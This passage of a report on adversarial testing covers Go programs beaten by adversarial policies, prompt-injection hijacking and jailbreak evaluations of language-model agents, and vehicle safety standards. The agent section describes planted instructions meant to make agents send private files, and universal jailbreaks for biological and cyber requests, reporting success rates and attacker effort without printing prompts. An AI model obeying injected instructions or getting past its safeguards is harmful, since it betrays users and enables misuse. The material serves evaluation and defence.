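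The opponent plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

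### Defended programs and new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the old opponent lost all 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU days against the defended versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

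Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one, they alternated between training an opponent and training a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the network's design had caused the weakness. The table shows how new opponents did. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

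| Defended program | Opponent | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round program | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round program | Newly trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
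| Nine-round program | Newly trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 78% |

All these opponents use some version of the ring trick. To a human, the versions differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one version often lost to the next. Another opponent, trained with 6% as much compute as the program, used an unrelated trick to win 91% of games against the program's December 2023 version at 512 visits.

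The defences still helped. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games to the opponents it had trained against, and new opponents had difficulty beating it when it explored more moves. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping any fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding it. In the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. However, training the last round's opponent took only 26% as much computing as all of the defended program's training, and training the new opponent took less than 5%.

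Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for the defender, because an opponent has few legal moves to choose from and the programs are so strong. Later experiments outside Go found similar weaknesses, although in much smaller systems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut a trained attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weakness.

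*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned simple games by playing against themselves, and measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which of their options to remove. In a small poker game with 50 states, well-chosen removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones, and in a version with 5,531 states they did 4.8 times as much. Longer training did not help the programs recover. An ordinary card player cannot remove an opponent's options, so these figures are better evidence of the value of choosing than of how the programs would do in a normal game.

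### Agents that read untrusted text

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works for a user. In *indirect prompt injection*, or agent hijacking, somebody plants instructions in this material to make the agent do something the user never asked for, such as sending private files to a stranger. A scenario consists of the user's task and everything the agent reads, so the admissible set can contain almost any text, and no fixed list of scenarios covers much of it.

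*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, describes attempts to hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside, where the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, so they did not depend on the details of the tasks used to develop them.

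In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against hijacking and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get help that a model's maker has forbidden. The original papers reported failure rates near zero for most of the defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks. Two of the defences had failure rates as low as 1% against a fixed set of attacks and above 95% against an adaptive one. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

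These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also allowed large computing budgets, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

Another competition compared complete models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that participants tried to cause 37 kinds of harmful behaviour, saw each agent's response and could revise their attack. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations would not influence which ones people attacked. They also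 switched off extended reasoning in ten of the models, so the results may not apply to those models in other settings.

The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and more capable models were not always more robust. In tests after the competition, attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A fixed set of attacks collected from less robust models will therefore tend to make a more robust model look safer than it is. The organisers have since repeated the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

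Some newer models do much better. According to Anthropic's results, reported by The Decoder, no attack hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence, and attackers don't choose their cases at random.

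A later release can lose such gains. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with two automated attack methods. The combined success rate rose from 2.72% for Fable 5 to 8.19% for its update, Fable 5.1, and was 5.76% for Opus 4.8. For the two Fable models, the combined rate is the average of the two methods' rates. With the update, the less thorough method's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, and the more thorough method's from 5.02% to 8.75%. A real attacker would use whichever method works better, so the average understates the risk.

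Part of the increase came from Fable 5.1 refusing fewer requests. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. When only answered prompts were counted, the gap in failure rates under the thorough method narrowed, with 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5, but a clear gap remained under the less thorough method. A model that refused every request would never fail such a test but would be useless, so reports of the failure rate should also give the share of requests the model answers.

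Repeating an attack can also raise its success rate. When CAISI ran attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. VentureBeat reports a similar increase for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent model released in February 2026. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

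If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 79%. Since it took 200, some cases must be much harder to break than others. An authority that asked only for "the failure rate" could receive any figure from zero to 79% for the same model, depending on the setting and the number of attempts.

### Hours of expert work

When every system fails sooner or later, a pass or fail result does little to distinguish them. An alternative is to report how much effort a failure takes. For a given kind of tester, the required effort is

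$$E_T = \min\{B : \hat{m}(T,B) < 0\},$$

the smallest budget with which that tester makes the system break its requirement. Tseng and colleagues use a similar measure when they count the computing needed to train a winning Go opponent.

UK AISI measures how much expert time it takes to find a *universal jailbreak*, which gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that testers found one in every system they examined, but the time needed for requests related to biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

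Davies puts the time needed to break a model's safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose parameters anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies attributes the progress to work on safeguards rather than to more capable models.

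In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to OpenAI documentation cited by the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

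*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures an attacker's effort in money. It estimates what the attacker would have to pay to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

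A measured time is an upper limit on the least effort required, just as the observed minimum is an upper limit on the true minimum. If one expert needs seven hours, another might need only one. The $14,000 figure has a similar weakness because it covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so none of these figures is a guarantee.

The first success may also make later ones much easier. Training the ring opponent took 2,223 GPU days, but the Go expert then needed only its game records to repeat the attack. If somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next user may need only minutes, at least until the maker blocks it. An effort rating therefore needs a date and is valid only while the known attacks stay secret or blocked.

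Such a rating helps a bank judge whether hijacking its agent would cost a thief more than the thief could steal. It tells a robotaxi passenger little, because hazards such as rain and careless drivers don't depend on how much an attacker can spend.

### Weapons and their enemies

In war, an opponent may have a government's budget and strong reasons to spend it on defeating a weapon. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires tests to show that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. The words "realistic and practicable" limit which enemy actions testers must consider, much as "reasonably foreseeable" limits the cases in the European rules for cars. Somebody still has to judge what a capable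 enemy might do.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains how the directive affects testing. Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data, which matters when an enemy changes tactics. After software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and any new operating state needs its own tests. The responsible service must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended attacks and resist interference, but no failure rate or minimum margin defines what is sufficient.

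The guidebook advises test teams but does not bind them. It recommends adversarial testing, in which testers probe a system as an enemy would, but warns that their assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. Repeated trials also wear out equipment, so a programme may need extra vehicles. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before service is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It therefore wants dedicated teams to keep testing systems after they enter service by trying to make them fail.

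*Runtime assurance* limits the damage when an opponent finds a weakness. A simple program, like the monitor that enforces a safe following distance between cars, takes over if the autonomous software approaches a safety limit. Testers can then try more aggressive scenarios without losing the vehicle. However, an enemy who deceives the sensors may defeat the monitor too. According to the guidebook, defining the limits and checking them in real time is also a significant challenge.

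The guidebook's methods for evaluating results include *task-based certification*, which means approving a system for particular tasks. This suits adversarial tests because an opponent's options depend on the task. For example, a drone that can navigate despite enemy jamming may still be easy to fool when it has to identify a vehicle.

### How much depends on the tester

A failure counts no matter how skilled the tester who found it, and the Go expert's wins show that others may be able to reproduce it with far less effort. Critics object that such trials measure the tester's skill as much as the system's quality. This objection is much stronger when a tester finds no failures, or when somebody uses the results to rank systems.

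The Go results show how ranking programs by their results against one opponent can mislead. The opponent trained against KataGo won 97.3% of games against the original program at 4,096 visits, but only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. Human players have since beaten both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with the ring trick, although such a ranking makes ELF OpenGo look almost immune. The opponent planned its moves by using KataGo's network to predict replies, even when it was playing another program, so its predictions were often wrong.

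One remedy is to give testers the same budget for every system, as FAR.AI did, and let them adapt to each one separately. The result then shows what a tester of this kind can achieve in, for example, 40 hours, though not what a better tester could do.

Using several independent teams reduces the chance of missing a fault. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a fault, and those chances are independent, the chance that three teams all miss it is 6.4%. If all three use the same methods, the chance could be close to 40%. Years of ordinary play did not expose KataGo's weakness, but one team using a different method found it, so variety among the testers may matter more than their number. Public competitions provide some variety, but their success rates also depend on who takes part and how long they keep trying.

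Testers can also publish evidence of their own ability, such as how quickly they find known faults in an older version. A clean result deserves more weight from a team that finds nine out of ten known faults than from one that finds two. But known faults may be easier to find than unknown ones. The newly trained Go opponent won only 4% of its games against the program with the nine-round defence at 4,096 visits, but the opponent from the last round won 42% against the same program, even though the program was exploring 16 times as much. The 4% win rate had seemed to be good evidence that the defence worked, because the new opponent's training method had already produced opponents that beat the original KataGo at high visit counts.

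## Standards that a regulator may test at any point in a range

When a system fails a test devised by an inventive tester, its maker can ask whether another tester would have found the same weakness. American vehicle law mostly avoids this argument by letting the regulator choose any test conditions within a range that the maker knows in advance.

In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities approve vehicle types before sale. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and must take reasonable care to ensure that this is true. The regulator, NHTSA, then buys some new vehicles and tests them. If a vehicle fails, the maker normally has to recall every vehicle with the same fault and repair it free of charge.

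### One test and a duty at every point

The regulator's freedom to choose test values depends on the word "any". Under section 571.4 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Explanation of usage*, "any" used with a range of values in a standard generally means all of them, and the agency may select any one for testing. In one of the rule's examples, a vehicle must pass "at any point between 18 and 22 inches above the ground". The agency may test it with a single impact, but the vehicle must be capable of passing at every height in that range. Similarly, a tyre must pass on whichever rim the agency picks from those the maker lists as suitable.

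The range is therefore an admissible set $S$, and the maker's duty is

$$h(s) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } s \in S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m^{*} \ge 0.$$

The law requires a true minimum of at least zero, even if the agency only ever tests one point.

When a regulator may test at any point in a range, makers have a reason to look for the hardest points themselves. Suppose a car fails in 2% of the combinations of speed and distance that a standard covers. If the regulator tests ten combinations at random, it has an 18% chance of finding a failure. If a recall would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $18 million, so a maker who cared only about money would make any repair that costs less than that before sale. A fixed, published list of tests would not give makers this reason to look for the hardest points.

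A voluntary commitment that 20 carmakers made in 2016 shows the weakness of fixed test points. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), one way for an automatic braking system to qualify was to take 10 mph off the car's speed in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph. A system that slowed the car from 25 to 15 mph but did nothing in the 12 mph test would have met this condition.

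The "any" rule makes the maker responsible for every point in the range, but it doesn't improve the evidence from a test. In the example, the car breaks the law but has an 82% chance of passing all ten random tests. The agency may test the point it considers hardest, but the rule doesn't require it to look for that point. A buyer who learns that a car passed NHTSA's test knows how it did at the points tested, and has to rely on the maker's care for the rest of the range.

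### Practicable, needed and objective

Congress requires NHTSA's standards to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. Two appeals court decisions from the 1970s explain what these requirements mean for tests.

In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers challenged a standard that would in practice have required airbags. The court accepted that NHTSA may require technology that makers have not yet fully developed. But it held that an objective test must be able to give "identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated", and that the outcome must be based on instrument readings, not human opinion. The crash-test dummy did not meet the requirement for repeatable results because its specification did not adequately define, for example, how far the neck should bend. Two dummies could therefore both match the specification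 and give different readings. The court sent the standard back to the agency so that it could specify a better dummy.

*Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978) concerned the brakes of heavy lorries. The court found the stopping requirements neither reasonable nor practicable when they took effect, because there was evidence that the new anti-lock devices could fail and make lorries more dangerous. There was also a dispute about how to measure the slipperiness of the test surface. The court said makers are entitled to testing criteria they can rely on with certainty. Otherwise a maker could test a lorry carefully, certify it in good faith and then have it fail on a different track.

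Letting the agency test at any point in the range is compatible with both decisions. The maker knows the whole range, can run the same tests at the edges and can repeat any test that the agency reports as a failure.

These standards are harder to reconcile with tests in which an opponent improvises. If a human tester drives the other car and decides during the run when to brake, the result depends partly on the tester's skill, and the manufacturer cannot run the same test beforehand. A computer-controlled test can have the same problem if it depends on random draws. Weng and colleagues got markedly different risk estimates from repeated runs of an accelerated traffic test, so that test would be a poor basis for a recall.

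An agency could still use an improvising opponent to find failures. It would record the opponent's movements, check that they lie within a published range, and replay them as a fixed script for the official test. This works well only if the tested car behaves the same way each time. For other cars, the agency might instead publish the program that controls the opponent, since anyone could run it. But the two decisions concerned a dummy and a road surface, and do not settle whether such a program would be objective enough.

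The question may soon matter for driverless cars. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess their performance, and NHTSA expects to use tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

### No contact at up to 100 km/h

FMVSS 127, the standard for automatic emergency braking, applies these principles to a system that has to perceive its surroundings. It covers new cars and light trucks with human drivers. Congress ordered such a standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. NHTSA (2024) explains the requirements in detail in its November answer to the industry's objections.

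The standard sets two requirements with different speed ranges. A vehicle must brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. It must also pass track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h without touching the target, which is a dummy vehicle or a mannequin. In some of these tests, a robot also presses the brake pedal.

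Only the second duty has a measurable minimum. At 130 km/h, a car must brake for a vehicle ahead, but the standard has no test for whether it brakes early or hard enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent". The agency declined and let carmakers choose the timing, as long as their choice is not clearly erroneous.

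NHTSA will not run the track tests in rain or when fog, smoke or dust reduces visibility, and it tests the equipment as new. If a sensor is blocked or faulty, the system may reduce its performance or switch itself off, provided it warns the driver. The requirement that a car not hit a pedestrian therefore applies to a working system in clear weather, in daylight or darkness.

Before a test, NHTSA may drive the car in any direction for any length of time. The industry worried that thousands of miles of driving would wear out the tyres. The agency replied that the open-ended drive is meant to stop manufacturers from designing a system that recognises the start of a test. The car must also stay switched on between this drive and the test, which limits the drive to one tank of fuel or one battery charge.

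One group of tests shows how difficulty varies within a range. Two cars travel at 80 km/h, any distance from 12 to 40 metres apart, and the one in front brakes. Suppose it brakes at 0.5 g (half the acceleration due to gravity) and the car behind can brake at 0.9 g, the figure the Alliance used in one of its calculations. To avoid a collision, the car behind must reach full braking within about 1.5 seconds if the gap is 12 metres, or about 2.8 seconds if it is 40 metres.

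The Alliance complained that NHTSA's 2023 tests covered only the 12-metre distance. The agency answered that shorter distances are generally harder, and that it had tested earlier models at 40 metres. This is a reasonable argument that the technology can do the job, but it would be a weaker argument that a particular car complies, because some of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested failed easier cases after passing harder ones.

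### What production cars did on the track

In 2024 the Alliance called the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) "practically impossible with available technology". To support the requirement, NHTSA relied mainly on its 2023 track tests of production cars. The best car avoided contact in every test except three of five runs with a braking car ahead, when it hit that car at about 5 km/h or less. When the braking-car test was run at 80 km/h with a 12-metre gap, one car avoided contact in every run and another in two runs out of five.

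These results do not support the claim that the standard is "practically impossible" to meet. A car that was braking at 0.9 g when it hit one braking at 0.5 g, at a speed difference of 5 km/h, needed only about 25 centimetres more to avoid the collision. Starting to brake two hundredths of a second earlier would have been enough. The best-performing car cost less than the average new car, and its makers had not designed it for this standard.

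NHTSA writes that a tested vehicle was able to meet the requirements, but the best car touched the target in three tests, so it would have failed the agency's own standard. The agency's better argument is that the law lets it require new technology, so no existing car has to meet every requirement already. It also points to rapid improvement. In an IIHS test in which cars approached a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share of models that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

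The Alliance read the agency's data differently. It pointed out that fewer than half of the tested vehicles avoided hitting a vehicle ahead in every run at 64 km/h, and that none avoided a pedestrian in every run at 65 km/h in the dark. The second claim conflicts with NHTSA's statement that the best car passed all the pedestrian tests in 2023, so the two sides were presumably using different rounds of testing.

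Carmakers also feared that a system sensitive enough to avoid every contact would sometimes brake when there was no danger and cause a rear-end crash. NHTSA had no data to estimate how often this would happen, and the industry supplied none. The agency assumed that false braking would be no more common than in existing cars. It estimated the standard's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so false braking would have to do a great deal of harm to outweigh the benefits.

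However, the standard contains ranges of situations in which a car must brake, but only two tests of situations in which it must not. NHTSA handles other false braking through its power to order recalls for safety defects, so drivers may encounter the problem before the agency does. A maker who tunes a car only to pass the standard has much more reason to make it brake too often than too rarely.

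Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The best car in the 2023 tests would have passed with this allowance. NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits from automatic braking for pedestrians, and considered this too large to accept for an unmeasured reduction in false braking.

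### When the tolerances add up

The industry did find one test that was too hard. A mannequin steps out from behind a parked vehicle, which should stand one metre from the side of the tested car's path. The tested car may be up to 15 centimetres off its intended path, and the parked vehicle up to 10 centimetres out of place, so the gap can shrink to 75 centimetres.

The Alliance calculated that a car 1.57 metres wide would have about 0.35 seconds to detect the mannequin and begin braking with the normal positions, and 0.15 seconds with the worst permitted positions, which it said no system could manage. NHTSA confirmed the problem and changed the positions so that the tolerances can no longer reduce the gap below one metre. In 2025 the Department of Transportation delayed the effective date of this and the other amendments.

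A carmaker has to comply at every point the agency may test, so a tolerance that looks like an allowance for imprecise test equipment also adds to the tests the car must pass. Several small tolerances can combine into a scenario that nobody intended. An agency can look for such combinations with the same search programs that testers use on cars, preferably before it publishes the standard.

### Every run or five out of seven

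A car can pass a test and fail the same test an hour later. Under FMVSS 127, one contact in a valid run is a failure. The industry asked NHTSA to accept a car that passes five runs out of seven or three out of five, or one that fails its first run and then passes three in a row.

It pointed to FMVSS 135, the standard for ordinary brakes, which allows several attempts. NHTSA replied that the standard allows them because human test drivers need three or four stops to get the best performance from the brakes. In the tests for automatic braking, the system or a robot applies the brakes, so there is no human error to allow for.

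The Alliance also listed other causes of variation, such as temperature, worn asphalt and the aim of the headlamps. According to its figures, the coefficient of road friction falls from about 0.98 at 2°C to 0.92 at 50°C. At 100 km/h, that lengthens the stopping distance from about 40.1 to 42.7 metres. A maker can allow for this by having the car brake about a tenth of a second earlier. NHTSA added that repeated runs would not remove such effects, because the track is much the same from one run to the next.

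The choice of criterion makes a large difference for cars that sometimes fail. This table shows the chance of passing at one test point if the runs are independent:

| Share of runs in which the car hits the target | One run | Five runs, all clean | At least three of five clean | At least five of seven clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 59% | 99% | 97% |
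| 1 in 5 | 80% | 33% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 in 5 | 60% | 8% | 68% | 42% |

A car that hits the pedestrian in one run out of five would usually pass under either of the industry's pass rates. But it would pass 80% of the time if the agency ran the test only once, so requiring every run to pass is strict only if the agency does enough runs.

FMVSS 127 does not fix the number of test runs. The Alliance objected that the agency could keep testing a car until it failed. NHTSA replied that it would not count a failure caused by wear, and that any limit on the number of runs would be arbitrary. This does not address failures that happen by chance. A car with a 1% chance of hitting the target in each run has an even chance of failing within 69 runs, even if its brakes and tyres stay as good as new. Its maker could run hundreds of tests before sale and still not be certain that the agency would never record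 a contact. The law requires only reasonable care from makers, which reduces the problem, but how much testing is enough remains unclear.

Whether a pass rate is appropriate depends on what caused the failed run. If the mannequin moved too early or the track was wet, the run was not a valid test and the agency should repeat it. If the car's software reacted late under the specified conditions, the same thing can happen on the road, where the car has only one chance to avoid the pedestrian. *Chrysler* doesn't require the agency to excuse such a failure, because the variation is in the product. In that case, the test was unreliable because the dummy, a measuring instrument, varied.

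The strict criterion therefore suits a minimum requirement better. A much higher pass rate would be easier to defend, but confirming it would take many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that under 5% of runs fail, for example, takes 59 runs without a failure. NHTSA could learn more from a few runs by recording the margin as well as whether the car touched the target.

### A lawsuit on hold and a later deadline

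The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case on 28 February so that the new administration could review the standard. In March 2026, the government told the court that it was preparing to propose changes. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case was still paused on 22 April 2026.

According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the proposal of 24 November 2026 would move the deadline for most makers from September 2029 to September 2031 and give small makers until September 2032. It would also clarify the tolerances for test speeds and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions.

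In 2024 the agency justified the 2029 date partly by how quickly cars were improving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. This weakens the case for 2029, but it does not show that cars cannot meet the requirement by 2031.

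The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and finds it confounding that the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A House bill, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would set a deadline of no later than 1 September 2029.

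As of early December 2026, the 2029 deadline remains in force because the extension is only a proposal. NHTSA is asking for evidence on whether makers can meet the no-contact requirement and how often cars brake for no reason, but it has not proposed dropping the requirement.

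## Approval by safety case and authority-chosen tests

Under Europe's *type approval* system, an authority can refuse a driverless vehicle it has doubts about before the maker sells any. Because the authority can run only a small fraction of the possible tests, the maker supplies a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The authority then picks tests to check that argument.

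### What the authority tests and what the maker argues

The pass criteria in EU Regulation 2022/1426 cover untested as well as tested combinations of parameters, so the manufacturer has to show that $h(s) \ge 0$ throughout a set with many dimensions, including speed, road curvature, brightness and number of lanes.

Under the European Commission's procedure, the maker declares the system's limits and the authority chooses combinations to test within them. These must give "sufficient test coverage", which the regulation doesn't define. The maker must convince the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in conditions the authority doesn't test.

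Most conditions stay untested because there are too many combinations to run. Suppose an authority wants to cover cut-ins with five closing speeds, five distances, three sideways speeds, three patterns of braking or accelerating, three kinds of vehicle, two light levels and two kinds of weather. Testing every combination once takes 2,700 runs. At ten minutes each, that is 450 hours on the track for one kind of manoeuvre, without repeats.

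The regulation therefore lists types of test and leaves the exact values to the authority. The authority must run or witness the listed tests within the vehicle's ODD, and it may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone. The cut-in tests must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. In the false-braking test, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something harmless, such as a manhole cover or a small branch.

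The authority may add scenarios from the ODD and introduce faults to see how the vehicle responds. It also has far more information than a black-box tester, because it reads the maker's hazard analysis and can inspect confidential material at the maker's offices. For example, if the maker has compared its simulator with real driving only on dry roads, the authority can ask for tests on a wet track.

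However, the regulation does not require the authority to search for the worst case. The authority makes spot checks to establish that the maker's argument is "understandable and logical" and that the test plans are robust enough. When a vehicle passes, its minimum performance has been observed only across the cases tested, and the maker's argument covers the rest. That argument may include proofs, but it usually depends on simulation. The maker must therefore show how well its simulator matches physical tests, estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary.

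The authority also audits the maker's *safety management system*, which is its organisation and procedures for designing and testing vehicles and for tracking and repairing failures. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. Good procedures make the maker more likely to find a fault, but they don't show how low the margin can fall.

Once the evidence satisfies the authority, the regulation treats the remaining risk as acceptable for putting the vehicle type into service. The maker is still responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime.

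### Random objects in a car park

In March 2026 the European Commission added rules for automated valet parking, a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for vehicles with this feature. These rules give the authority more control over the tests. Under the 2022 text, additional scenarios "can be executed" at the authority's request, but for parking they "shall be executed". The authority also sets the pass criteria, based on the regulation's requirements.

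In one test, the tester places objects that are hard for the sensors to detect, such as ones that barely stand out from the background, at random positions in the vehicle's path. A maker can prepare for this kind of object but not for its exact position. Random placement is still a weaker test than deliberate placement, because a tester who knew the sensors could put a dark object where they are least likely to detect it.

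Another test uses the "smallest relevant object", placed in eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or near the top of a downward ramp. The maker specifies this object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system "is able to detect and react to", so a less capable system may get an easier test. If a system detects a standing child but misses a crawling infant, a literal reading of the definition allows the maker to specify the standing child. The vehicle must still avoid collisions with all road users, including the infant, but this test would not reveal that the system misses the infant. An authority could check for this by asking for a smaller dummy as an additional scenario.

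### Two UN regulations with different legal effects

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, WP.29, approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. There are two because countries have different legal systems for vehicles. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) belongs to a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

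After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country may accept it but postpone applying it.

The GTR has no common starting date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must tell WP.29 why.

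The GTR requires makers to have a safety management system, a safety case and a programme for monitoring vehicles after sale, and to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. Regulation 185 takes a similar approach. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley reads the GTR the same way in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), noting that it does not prescribe a single performance figure.

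The maker tests scenarios it chooses, and the assessor can run or order *confirmatory tests* to check the maker's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a change prepared for the June vote clarifies that the GTR's detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when someone conducts or requires such tests. This seems to allow an assessment without confirmatory track tests, whereas an EU authority must always run or witness some physical tests.

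The January draft of the GTR stated some minimum requirements in words. The system had to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and its driving behaviour was not to cause collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the association that sued over the American braking standard, supported adopting the GTR but objected to both requirements. It argued that nobody can yet measure the human standard objectively, and that the ban on causing collisions makes no allowance for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the limits of braking.

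The objection to the human standard is strong, since the two reference drivers in UN Regulation 157 gave very different results in the same near-crashes. The objection to the collision rule is weaker, because the rule forbids only *causing* a collision, and a car that cannot avoid somebody who suddenly pulls out has not necessarily caused one. A blocked sensor is a harder case, since the manufacturer might have been able to design the car to detect the blockage and slow down.

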